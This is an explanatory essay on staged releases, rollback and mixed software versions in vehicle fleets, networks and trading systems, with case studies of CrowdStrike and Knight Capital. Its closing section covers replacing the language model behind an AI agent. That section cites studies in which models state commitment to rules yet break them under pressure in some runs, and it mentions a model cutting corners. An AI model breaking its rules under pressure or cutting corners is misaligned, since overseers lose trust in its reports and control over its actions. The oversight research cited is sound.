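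In shadow running, the new policy computes commands that the vehicle does not use, as it did briefly in the 1995 replacement procedure. Engineers may run the policy this way across the whole fleet for weeks before a release. Shadow running tests the installed program on real processors and sensors, including whether its commands arrive on time.

Shadow running does not show how other people react to the new policy, because the old policy still controls the vehicle. A driver used to the old policy's braking may be following too closely when a vehicle running the new one brakes 3 m earlier.

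The first real use reveals how units react to the new policy, so it matters which units receive it first. Suppose 10 vehicles in a fleet of 10,000 have an unusual brake part that the new policy handles badly. A random 1% of the fleet has only about a 10% chance of including any of them, and running that group for longer doesn't improve the chance. Engineers should instead choose a first group that contains every hardware version and every type of route.

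| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Software crashes, impossible commands, errors in the braking figure | Anything that depends on the new policy's own actions |
| Shadow running | Late commands, faulty installations, unexpected sensor readings | Reactions of other people, response of the vehicle to new commands |
| Small share of units | Other drivers' reactions, frequent defects | Rare defects, effects of many new units together |
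| Wider shares | Rarer defects, overload of shared services | Conditions that have not occurred yet, such as the first ice |

Shared services need particular attention in the wider stages. If the new policy requires help from remote staff more often, they may keep up with 100 vehicles but fall behind with 10,000. Waymo's remote staff fell behind on requests for help during the San Francisco power cut.

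### How long a stage has to last

If a defect causes failures at random at a rate of r per unit-hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T unit-hours is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when rT is about 3. Engineers therefore need about 30,000 unit-hours of operation to have a 95% chance of seeing a defect that causes one failure per 10,000 unit-hours. If a fleet has already run for T unit-hours without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T.

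The table applies this to the fleet of 10,000 units, all running continuously. Every column except the second to last concerns the defect that occurs once in 10,000 unit-hours.

| Share released | Chance of seeing the defect on the first day | Time for a 95% chance | Failure-free time to show a rate below one in a million hours | Failures during a 6-hour reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 300 hours | 3.4 years | 0.06 |
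| 10% | 91% | 30 hours | 125 days | 0.6 |
| 100% | over 99.9% | 3 hours | 12.5 days | 6 |

A single day at 1% is therefore poor evidence about this defect. If engineers then released the policy directly to the full fleet, they would have a 79% chance of releasing the defect too, and about six more failures would follow the first before they could react.

Waiting 300 hours at 1% is safer but slow. A day at 1% followed by 28 hours at 10% provides the same 30,000 unit-hours in just over two days. However, if the defect appears at the 10% stage, there are 0.6 failures during the reaction instead of 0.06.

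Releasing the policy in stages reduces the number of failures between the first one and the moment when engineers stop the release. It does not prevent the first failure, which takes 10,000 unit-hours to appear on average, whether 100 vehicles run for 100 hours or the whole fleet runs for one. Reacting faster also reduces the number of later failures. If a computer could withdraw the new policy within 6 minutes, even a full release would lead to only about 0.1 further failures from this defect. However, a fast reaction does not help with a defect that strikes every unit at the same instant.

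No early stage can establish an accident rate of one in a million hours, because the 3.4 years required is longer than most versions of a policy stay in use. Engineers can learn more quickly by counting events that are more common than accidents, such as takeovers by the fallback, late checks, and differences between predicted and measured braking. If accidents are a thousand times rarer than takeovers, engineers can detect a change in the takeover rate long before a change in the accident rate. But the two rates may not change together, since a new policy could cause fewer takeovers and still cause an accident that the decision module cannot detect.

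### When to stop the release

A collision caused by the new policy should stop the release at once, without a statistical test. Other events, such as needless emergency stops, also happen under the old policy, so engineers have to decide whether the new policy causes more of them.

A standard significance test is designed to be used once, so running one every hour and stopping at the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 19% chance of at least one if engineers apply it after each of 10 equal batches of data, and about a 37% chance with 100 batches. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe developers at Netflix who tested repeatedly in this way to catch faults early. The false alarms sent developers looking for faults that did not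 exist, and such alarms can make people lose trust in the test.

A sequential test is valid however often anyone looks at it. Suppose the old policy makes one needless emergency stop per 1,000 unit-hours, and engineers want to know if the new one makes more. They keep a score that starts at 1. Every emergency stop doubles it, and it shrinks steadily by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 1,000 unit-hours. After n stops in T unit-hours, the score is

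2ⁿ × e^(−T/1000)

The release stops if the score ever reaches 100. If the new policy is no worse than the old one, the average score never rises above 1, so the chance of the score ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100 (Ville's inequality), even if a computer checks it every second for years.

With 100 units running, the rule takes about five days to detect a doubling of the rate and about eight hours to detect a tenfold increase. The worst policies therefore spend the least time on the road, and engineers don't have to choose the length of the test in advance.

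Lindon and colleagues use a more general test, which compares a randomly chosen group of users on the new software with a similar group on the old. For vehicles, this would mean watching both groups on the same days, so that bad weather affects them equally. The test compares all the measurements in each group as well as the averages, because a new version can make the worst cases much worse without changing the average. For a vehicle, these would be the closest stops to an obstacle.

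For each group, the program draws a curve showing what share of measurements lies below each value, with an uncertainty band around it. The bands are wide enough to contain the true curves at every moment of the test with, say, 99% confidence. If the bands separate anywhere, the versions differ. To keep the test from running forever when nothing is wrong, the program also ends it once the bands are narrow enough to rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the developers have set.

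Frequent checking requires more data. With 10,000 measurements and a 1% error allowance, the formula that Lindon and colleagues use gives a band that extends 2.9 percentage points above and below the curve. A band meant for a single check extends 1.6 points. Engineers would need more than three times as many measurements to make the first band as narrow as the second.

At Netflix, the method detected an increase in the delay before a video starts about 65 seconds into a test. It detected another fault, which stopped videos from playing on several devices, in about 11 seconds. According to Lindon and colleagues, the earlier method would have needed at least 30 minutes for each.

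Netflix can work this fast because viewers start videos all the time. The team warns that tests take longer for rarely used devices, and that usage may change over the day during such a test, which breaks one of its assumptions. A vehicle fleet has the same problem with most safety events because they are rare. A sequential test makes the best use of the data as they arrive, but it cannot shorten the 300 hours needed to see a rare defect at the 1% stage.

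### Counting the evidence from before the release

The waiting times in the table don't reflect anything engineers knew before the release, including the proof. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how to include this knowledge. They ask only whether the fleet will get through its next period of operation without a mishap, which is a more modest question than whether the failure rate is below one in a million.

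Let p be the engineers' confidence, before the release, that the policy has no fault that could cause a mishap. If there is a fault, let x be the chance that it would have stayed hidden during the operation so far. Suppose the next period is k times as long as the past one. A faulty policy then survives both periods with probability x^(1+k), so after a past period without mishaps, the chance of none in the next period is

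(p + (1 − p)x^(1+k)) / (p + (1 − p)x)

Since x is unknown, the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. A very frequent fault would already have appeared, and a very rare one will probably not appear in the next period either, so the worst case lies between them. With p = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst case is a fault with about a 69% chance of having stayed hidden, which gives a result of 94%.

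The table lists the prior confidence required for 95% confidence in the next period, from the calculations by Bishop and colleagues.

| Next period compared with the past one | Prior confidence required |
|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

Suppose engineers are 92% confident in the new policy and run it on 100 units for 30 days, or 3,000 unit-days, without a mishap. They can then be 95% confident that the next 15,000 unit-days will also be free of mishaps, which is enough to run 1,000 units for 15 days. If those days pass without a mishap, the total of 18,000 unit-days supports another 90,000, or 9 days with the full fleet of 10,000. If those 9 days also pass without a mishap, the next period can be 54 days. The method gives engineers a reason for each increase and a date by which they must review it. Had they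 gone directly from 100 units to 10,000, the first 30 days would have supported only a day and a half of operation with the full fleet.

Fleet growth quickly shortens the period for which the operator has a given level of confidence. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run in a restricted area for 24 months, and production then adds 10 vehicles a month. The period of 95% confidence drops to 10 months. If production adds only three vehicles a month in the first year, the period never drops below 15.4 months.

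The result depends heavily on p, the confidence that the world model, the specification and the installed code are all right. A proof does not make p equal to 1. Bishop and colleagues recall that expensively verified systems have failed badly. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. If p is 0.5, the 3,000 unit-days at the first stage support only 600 more unit-days, and 1,000 units would use those up in about 14 hours.

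Bishop and colleagues think that a high value of p is plausible for a simple safety system in a controlled place such as a mine or a factory, and they mention a system that brakes when its laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle. The vehicle in the running example fits this description. They do not claim this for self-driving cars on public roads, where the dangers are too varied and the software relies on machine learning. To show with 95% confidence that such cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average US driver, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which Strigini (2021) notes would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving. Even if experts were 90% confident beforehand that the cars were a hundred times safer than required, the company would still need 69 million miles, which would take 100 cars more than three years.

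The method also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Thirty days of driving in summer don't support a prediction about winter. An upgrade halfway through the release also breaks the assumption, unless engineers can show that it doesn't make the policy less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions later results that use a system's record before a change to support claims about it afterwards, provided there is reason to believe the change is an improvement. The old policy's years of safe driving can therefore count towards the new one only if engineers can argue that the new policy is an improvement. This is hard to argue after an amendment that changes where every vehicle brakes.

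A single mishap also removes all the confidence, because it proves that the policy has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early in a release, when a mishap is a strong warning. This approach is no use for a large fleet of acceptable but imperfect cars, which will eventually have accidents. They leave that case to later work.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but more than eight million devices had crashed.

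CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The update contained two new rules for recognising a type of attack. A definition file stated that each rule could use 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the mismatch did no harm. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and the computer crashed.

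The company ran manual and automated tests when it developed the feature, including a fixed set of 12 automated test cases, and stress-tested it on several operating systems. All 12 cases accepted any value in the 21st field, as did the rules in the first few updates, which ran without trouble on customers' computers. Before the July update went out, a program called the Content Validator checked the new rules and passed them, because it relied on the definition file and expected 21 inputs.

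The validator's check had the same flaw as a proof about a policy that uses the wrong world model. It was correct for a program that supplied 21 inputs, but no running program did. The success of earlier updates was also falsely reassuring, because their rules ignored the 21st field and the July update was the first to use it.

CrowdStrike did not release the rules in stages. The company classed them as configuration data rather than code, and wanted them to reach customers quickly so that the software could respond to new attacks. A computer with the new rules crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant type of activity, so a first group of a few hundred machines would probably have revealed the defect within minutes. The long waits in the fleet example apply to rare defects. A short first stage with very few units is enough to catch defects that affect every unit, and these can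 do the most damage in a full release.

Withdrawing the file also did not repair computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online.

CrowdStrike then changed its program to check that an input exists before reading it, and its build tools to compare the number of inputs defined with the number supplied. Its automated tests now use a particular value in every field, and the company tests every new set of rules instead of relying on its test of the first set. It releases new rules to a small test group and then to successively wider groups, which it calls deployment rings. It waits and collects data before each expansion, and withdraws the rules if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates.

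The changes address both the particular fault and the lack of stages, which is sensible because the next fault will probably be different. The report doesn't give the rings' sizes or waiting times, so an outsider cannot calculate which defects they would catch. Letting customers control when they update also has a drawback. A hospital has good reason to wait until others have tried an update, but if every customer with unusual equipment waits, the early rings will contain only ordinary machines.

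### Rules for releasing updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates to road vehicles in the countries that apply it. For each update, the manufacturer has to record the update's purpose, the functions it may affect, whether it affects the vehicle's legal approval, the conditions for installing it, and confirmation that it has passed verification and validation. The software company itemis explains that manufacturers must also always know which software versions belong to an approved configuration. These records help engineers confirm that a vehicle is running the version they proved.

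If installing an update while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer has to ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the installation ends. This avoids most of the problems of switching policies while the vehicle is moving, but a parked vehicle can still be somewhere the new rule doesn't allow, like the one standing 3 m from the obstacle.

If an over-the-air update fails, the regulation requires the vehicle to be able to restore its previous software or enter a safe state, meaning a mode of operation without unreasonable risk (Zastrow, 2021, slides for the carmaker Stellantis). An update may begin only if the vehicle has enough power to complete it, and the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded.

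These provisions concern updates that fail to install. CrowdStrike's file installed without error, so a rule of this type would not have stopped it. Restoring the previous software may also bring back a policy that follows only the old specification, so the safe state is the better choice after an urgent amendment. The regulation does not require manufacturers to release updates in stages.

Regulators are still revising the system. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks these negotiations, lists a May 2026 proposal to let manufacturers get separate approvals for the software in new vehicles and in vehicles already registered.

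A maker that expects to keep improving the AI software in a medical device may otherwise need a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that makers submit a plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one.

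Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which changes still require a new application. A plan therefore works for anticipated changes, much like the shields that engineers compute in advance for zones that might close. It is little help with an unexpected amendment, such as one that follows an accident. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable duties.

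The plan covers how a maker will put changes into use, so it is a natural place for the details of a staged release. A maker could specify the size of the first group, the events it will count, the score at which it will halt the release, and the person who can order the next increase. The FDA would then review these choices before the first update exists, when nobody is under pressure to finish a release that has already begun.

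## Running mixed versions and rolling back

During a staged release, some vehicles follow the old specification while others follow the amended one, often for weeks. Neither version's proof covers encounters between vehicles that follow different specifications.

### Two vehicles at a crossing

Suppose the old version gives way to any vehicle on its right, and the new version gives way to any vehicle that reaches the crossing before it. Vehicles A and B approach at right angles. B is on A's right, but A arrives a second earlier.

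| A runs | B runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | B goes first |
| new | new | A goes first |
| new | old | Both go and may collide |
| old | new | Both wait indefinitely |

Mixing the two rules is dangerous only in cases where they give different results. If B had arrived first, both rules would have let B through, and the mixture would have been harmless.

If a share s of the fleet runs the new version and vehicles meet at random, both vehicles go in s(1 − s) of these disputed meetings. That is about 1% of them when 1% of the fleet has the new version, 9% at 10%, 25% at 50% and zero at 100%. A first stage of 1% therefore gives little warning of what will happen at 50%. Longer stages provide more evidence about the new policy but also cause more meetings between the two versions.

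A decision module may prevent the collision if it allows for the worst the other vehicle could do. If it assumes that the other vehicle follows the same rule, it will let both vehicles proceed.

### Waiting, or switching everyone together

One remedy is to replace a unit only while it is idle and no other unit needs it. Engineers call this state quiescence, and Kramer and Magee (1990) take this approach in *The Evolving Philosophers Problem*. Neighbouring units have to finish the tasks they share with the unit and start no new ones until the change is complete, because a task already under way may soon need the unit even if it is idle now.

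The vehicles that might meet at the crossing all have to be idle during the update, because a parked vehicle updated separately could drive off and meet one still running the old policy. The operator might therefore have to stop every vehicle in a district at three in the morning. A power plant or a hospital may never have an hour when everything can stop.

Another remedy is to switch all vehicles in two phases. The operator first installs the new version beside the old one on every vehicle but leaves it inactive. Once every vehicle has confirmed the installation, the operator activates the new version everywhere at a set time. This nearly eliminates the mixed period, but the operator can no longer find other defects in a small first group before the rest switch. A vehicle without radio contact may miss the activation signal, and a vehicle that is in a crossing when the switch happens may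 start under one rule and finish under the other.

### One version for each task

*Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem in computer networks where a central program sets the rules of every switch. Even if all the switches changed simultaneously, packets already in transit would pass some switches under the old rules and the rest under the new ones.

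In one example, a network must block remote logins by guests and unknown users but allow them for students and staff. At first, one filter inspects all the untrusted traffic, while the students' traffic passes through a second filter that inspects nothing. The operators want the second filter to take over the guests' traffic and inspect it. Changing the second filter first blocks the students' logins, while redirecting the guests first lets the guests' logins through uninspected. This change can be made safely in four steps, including a wait for packets in transit, but some changes have no safe order.

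The solution is to stamp each packet with a version number when it enters the network. The operators first give the inner switches the new rules, which apply only to packets with the new number. They then configure the edge switches to stamp packets with that number, so every packet follows one set of rules from entry to exit.

Reitblatt and colleagues prove that if a network update handles each packet entirely under the old rules or entirely under the new ones, it preserves every property of a single packet's path that both sets of rules satisfy, such as never looping. They also prove the converse, that any update preserving all such properties must handle each packet this way. Operators can therefore check the old and new rules separately, without checking the intermediate states.

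The theorem does not cover relations between packets, such as whether they arrive in order. A collision is a relation between two trips, so assigning a version to each trip would not prevent it. Vehicle A could follow the new version for its whole trip while vehicle B follows the old one. The version has to be assigned to each meeting instead. Both vehicles need to carry both versions and agree by radio which one to use before either enters the crossing. A vehicle without a confirmed agreement should give way. The transition requirement also has to permit the old rule at meetings that use the old version.

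Keeping two versions takes memory and processing time. In networks, the basic method installs the whole new set of rules and later removes the whole old one, however small the change. Reitblatt and colleagues reduce this overhead by applying new version numbers only to the paths that change.

### Making the new version safe beside the old one

Operators can also require every new version to be safe alongside the version it replaces. The new crossing rule fails this test, but an intermediate version can pass it by going only when both the old and new rules allow it. The other vehicle will then give way, whichever version it runs.

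The operator first replaces the old version with the cautious one, in stages, and then replaces the cautious version with the new one. Vehicles running the old version therefore never meet vehicles running the new one. This takes two staged releases instead of one, and two cautious vehicles both stop at every disputed meeting. They need another rule to get moving again, such as waiting a random few seconds, moving off slowly if the other vehicle is still stationary, and stopping if it moves.

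Majority voting among copies does not help, because no number of upgraded computers lets the new version act while the old one still guards against its errors. Sha and colleagues described this as the upgrade paradox. At the crossing, voting would fail even if every copy were perfect, because all of A's computers and all of B's would vote to go.

### What engineers have to check again

A vehicle contains many components, and each may be running a different version or its fallback. Ten components with two possibilities each give 1,024 combinations to check. Contracts between components reduce this work. Each contract states what a component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return.

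*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses contracts for a small rover that must never run out of power. The rover's planner chooses destinations and sends it back to the last charging station when the battery runs low. Its navigation component guarantees that the return will take no more energy than the outward journey. So if the rover has used 30% of its battery since the last station, the planner must send it back before the remaining charge falls below 30%.

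The proof has two parts: navigation keeps its guarantee, and the planner keeps the rover powered if navigation keeps that guarantee. Engineers who replace the navigation software have to repeat only the first part, and those who replace the planner have to repeat only the second. An amendment to the guarantee itself affects both parts.

When the rover's planner switches to its fallback and turns the rover back, navigation must switch to its fallback too, because the main navigation policy does not keep the energy guarantee and the fallback does. Engineers who roll back one component must therefore check whether another has to change with it.

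*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to groups of robots. Each robot has its own fallback and decision module, and every safety condition involving two neighbours is split into one condition for each. For example, if two approaching vehicles need a combined braking of at least 4 m/s², each must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and neither needs information about the other's plans. This rules out some safe combinations, such as one vehicle braking at 4 m/s² while the other does not brake.

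Engineers can replace the main policy in any robot without rechecking its neighbours. But the proof assumes that every robot uses the same fallback and switching rule, and an amendment can change both. Suppose the new rule requires a total of 5 m/s² from each pair of vehicles. A new vehicle contributes 2.5 m/s² and an old one only 2 m/s², so their total of 4.5 m/s² satisfies the old rule but not the new one. Until the old fallbacks are gone, new vehicles have to contribute 3 m/s² to make up the difference. The operator could instead upgrade every fallback and decision module before the new rule starts, then release the new main policy.

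### A study of 123 upgrade failures

In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 failures in eight open-source systems, including databases and file stores that run on many computers. They counted only failures that happen during an upgrade, not ordinary bugs in the new version. About two thirds of the failures affected all or most users.

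In 63% of cases, the cause was an incompatibility between two versions. Of these incompatibilities, 60% involved stored data and 40% messages between computers. Sometimes one version could not read the other's data. Other times it could, but interpreted the data differently, like two vehicles that both detect "A arrived first" but draw opposite conclusions.

Another 33% came from the upgrade procedure interfering with normal work. In one system, a program waited 30 seconds for a computer to restart, which was enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade. The program then treated the computer as permanently faulty and stored too few copies of new data. Outdated settings caused 3% of the failures and incompatible software libraries 2%.

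Most of these failures were easy to reproduce. None needed more than three computers, nearly 90% needed no special timing, and more than 80% occurred between consecutive versions. Yet 63% of the faults with a known version reached a public release. The usual tests run only one version at a time. Zhang and colleagues reused existing tests with two versions and found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. Engineers could likewise find the crossing hazard with two simulated vehicles and four combinations of versions. They should also test a rollback followed by a second upgrade.

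The sample came from bug reports that contained the word "upgrade", and Zhang and colleagues note that users may not report a failure they solved by returning to the old version. We therefore cannot estimate from this study how often a rollback works. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on these faults with a tool for finding incompatible data formats in storage systems.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

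Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how missing one server during a software deployment cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight was preparing its order router, which ran on eight servers, for a new trading programme due to start at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused the flag that had activated Power Peg, so an order with this flag would trigger the new code on an upgraded server but Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

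From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. Installing the code in stages gave no protection, because the trading programme it was written for had not yet started.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. That function used to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest the rest, so the eighth server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

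Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made things worse. They had not removed the flag from the incoming orders, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight also had no adequate control for comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

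### Rolling back after an amendment

Operators usually roll back to the version that worked before, but after an amendment that version may break the new rule. They should therefore roll back to either the old policy restricted by the new decision module or the new fallback alone. Operators may restore the unrestricted old policy only if it also satisfies the new rule, or if the people responsible withdraw the amendment. Withdrawing the amendment also changes the specification, so it needs its own transition requirement.

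A safe rollback has five conditions:

1. The system is in a state from which the rollback target can keep the rule in force, and enough time has passed since the last switch to keep the system stable.
2. The old policy can read the current data and messages, and its memory is up to date.
3. Some component or person will complete the duties that the new policy has taken on.
4. Vehicles that have rolled back are safe beside those that have not.
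5. The new decision module and fallback stay active throughout.

The last condition is easy to break if engineers released the module and the new policy as one package, because uninstalling the package removes both.

A gradual rollback can also make a mixed fleet more dangerous. If 90% of the fleet has the new crossing rule, both vehicles go in 9% of disputed meetings. As the rollback reduces that share to zero, it passes through 50%, where both vehicles go in 25% of disputed meetings. Before rolling back, the operator should make every vehicle give way whichever rule it has, or stop the vehicles until they all run the same version.

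Rollback is also too slow for an emergency, because a vehicle keeps moving while it loads the old policy. The fallback has to act first, and the rollback can follow once the vehicle has stopped.

### When rollback becomes impossible

Some steps in an upgrade are hard or impossible to reverse. If the new version converts stored data to a format the old one cannot read, restoring the old program does not restore the data. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2014 upgrade at Dropbox that caused severe data loss and took about two days to repair. A backup made before the upgrade helps only partly, because it lacks every delivery and request since then.

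The surroundings can change too. Once the patrol drone has moved to the right column of cells, people may return to the left column. The old mission would then endanger them, even if the drone still had the old software and a full battery.

Operators should therefore treat each such step as a separate decision and postpone it for as long as they may need to roll back. Until then, the new version can read both data formats but write only the old one, and the old no-fly zone can stay clear of people. Zhang and colleagues also recommend putting a version number, which Knight's flag lacked, in all stored data and messages so that a program can reject what it cannot interpret.

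### Deciding to roll back

Not every fault in a release calls for a rollback:

| Sign | First response |
|---|---|
| The new policy causes a collision | Use the fallback, stop the release and roll back |
| Fallback takeovers reach the limit set before the release | Stop the release and roll back |
| Old and new vehicles make conflicting moves | Make all vehicles give way under either rule |
| The brakes are weaker than the world model assumes | Increase the margin or stop, since the old policy may rely on the same figure |
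| A vehicle reports an unexpected version | Take it out of service and check the installation |
| Outputs do not match inputs, as at Knight | Disconnect the component, then look for the cause |

Before the release begins, the operator should set the limits and choose who can order a rollback. The SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without it, they kept looking for the cause while the losses grew. A computer can stop the release and activate the fallback automatically, but a person should usually approve the rollback, because it depends on data, duties and other vehicles that the computer may not be able to check.

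### Retiring the old policy

An old policy that nobody uses can still do harm, as Power Peg did nine years after Knight stopped using it. But removing it too early takes away a rollback target and may strand unfinished tasks. Before retiring the old policy, engineers should confirm that:

- **Every unit runs the new version.** Each vehicle has to report the fingerprint of the program it is running, including vehicles that were parked, under repair or out of contact during the release. A count of successful installations is not enough, because it may omit the one that nobody attempted.
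- **No old task remains.** A vehicle may still be on a trip that began under the old version, or the old policy may have accepted a delivery that nobody has completed.
- **Another rollback target works.** Engineers have to test it on the current data and under the current rule. The fallback may be sufficient if the system can safely stop for long enough to repair the new policy.
- **Nothing can start the old policy.** Engineers should search for settings, messages and flags that still refer to it, and should not give any of them a new meaning while old code could still read them.

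The second test can be difficult even in a computer network. Sukapuram and Barua (2023), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, point out that the basic two-phase method does not specify how to detect when the last packet under the old rules has left the network, so operators do not know exactly when they can delete those rules. A fleet operator can number every task and wait until each old one has ended or passed to the new policy. If a vehicle is out of contact, its tasks count as open until somebody finds it.

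Once all four tests pass, engineers should delete the old policy from the vehicles rather than just disable it. They should keep a copy elsewhere, with its proof and its logs, in case investigators need to reconstruct what a vehicle did.

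## Replacing the policy of an AI agent without a trusted world model

Engineers can use the braking vehicle's position and speed to predict where it will stop. They have no such formula for an AI agent that pays invoices, answers e-mail or looks after servers. Such an agent usually combines a language model with a program around it, called a harness. The harness gives the model its instructions, memory and the results of earlier steps. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that makes bank transfers, and the harness carries out the request. If an operator installs a different language model, the policy changes, even if every other file stays the same.

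Nobody has proved that either the old model or the new one will always follow its rules. Neither model therefore has a certified set, so engineers cannot look for a state that both proofs cover. They have to rely on the other parts of the method (the transition requirement, the fallback and the gate), but most of the assumptions behind those parts do not hold for an agent.

### What the earlier steps assume

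A vehicle can measure its own distance and speed, but part of an AI agent's state is on other people's computers, which the agent cannot inspect. If the agent asks a bank to send money and receives an error message, the bank may have refused the payment, or made it and failed to report it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the error alone does not prove that nothing happened.

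The world model is a harder problem, because no equation predicts how a supplier will react to an e-mail. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for machines that contain large AI models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They argue that verifying such a model directly is too difficult, because it is so large and because people struggle to specify what it should do. They would rather prove properties of the smaller parts around it, but they concede that any symbolic description of an open world will be incomplete.

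Whether an action is safe can depend on the meaning of a single word. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space and finds a backup folder named "active". The agent takes the name to mean that the backups are still in progress and deletes the contents, but the folder holds the only restore points for a live database. The command is correctly written and the agent has permission to run it. Whoever wrote the rules would have had to know what that folder was for in order to forbid the deletion.

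Stopping is a poor fallback for many tasks. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. Stopping also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Payments and messages often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own them once they are sent, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory.

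Speed is less of a problem for an agent than it was for the vehicle. In He and Yu's check, a panel of other language models reviews each action, which takes a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. That would be too slow for the vehicle, but an agent can usually wait between tool calls. Engineers can therefore use slow checks, even human ones, but it is difficult to know what to check.

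### What the new model inherits

Operators often assume that an agent will behave as before if the new model gets the same instructions and memory. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with three language models in 5,760 runs. Every run posed a dilemma from one of 12 regulated fields and then challenged the agent's first answer. Some scenarios added pressure, such as an urgent deadline or a manager's demand. In the main condition, each model had the same description of its role and the same three memories of having resisted such pressure.

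After the challenge, Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Switching between GLM and Gemma therefore changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points, while restarting the same model changed it by less than one. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was 2.5 points, but this result is weaker because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 and the team did not correct for multiple comparisons. GLM and DeepSeek did not differ measurably.

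Asking the models about their intentions would have revealed none of this, because all three expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. The shared role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the other two, so instructions that restrain one model may have little effect on its successor. With an ordinary significance test and independent runs, an operator needs about 600 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 3.3 points.

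An agent's memory may not survive the change of policy. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two small language models 48 invented histories and asked 160 questions about each. When one model had to rely on free-form notes written by the other, accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points in one direction of the swap and fell by 13.28 in the other. Records in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", carried over with almost no change. They also tried to repair the notes until the new model reached 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. This never worked without the original history, but with it the repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction.

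But *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that models given a predecessor's full transcript copy the habits they see in it, such as how to word a search or whether to check their work. When a larger model took over from a smaller one, it averaged 23.7 on shopping, travel and search tasks with the full transcript and 29.9 with summaries. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, it did better with the full transcript, averaging 28.6 compared with 14.7 with summaries.

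These tests measured success at tasks rather than safety. Even so, if an operator withdraws a model for cutting corners, showing its transcript to the replacement is risky. An operator can act on both findings by archiving the full history for repairs and giving the new model only fixed-format records of facts and unfinished duties.

The new model also inherits the old one's permissions, because passwords and access keys usually belong to the harness. It can then spend money or delete files using permissions granted on the basis of the old model's record. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model version changes. The operator discards the old baseline of normal behaviour, builds a new one, and reinstates the agent only after it passes validation. Nobody may waive this process for agents in the two highest-risk tiers.

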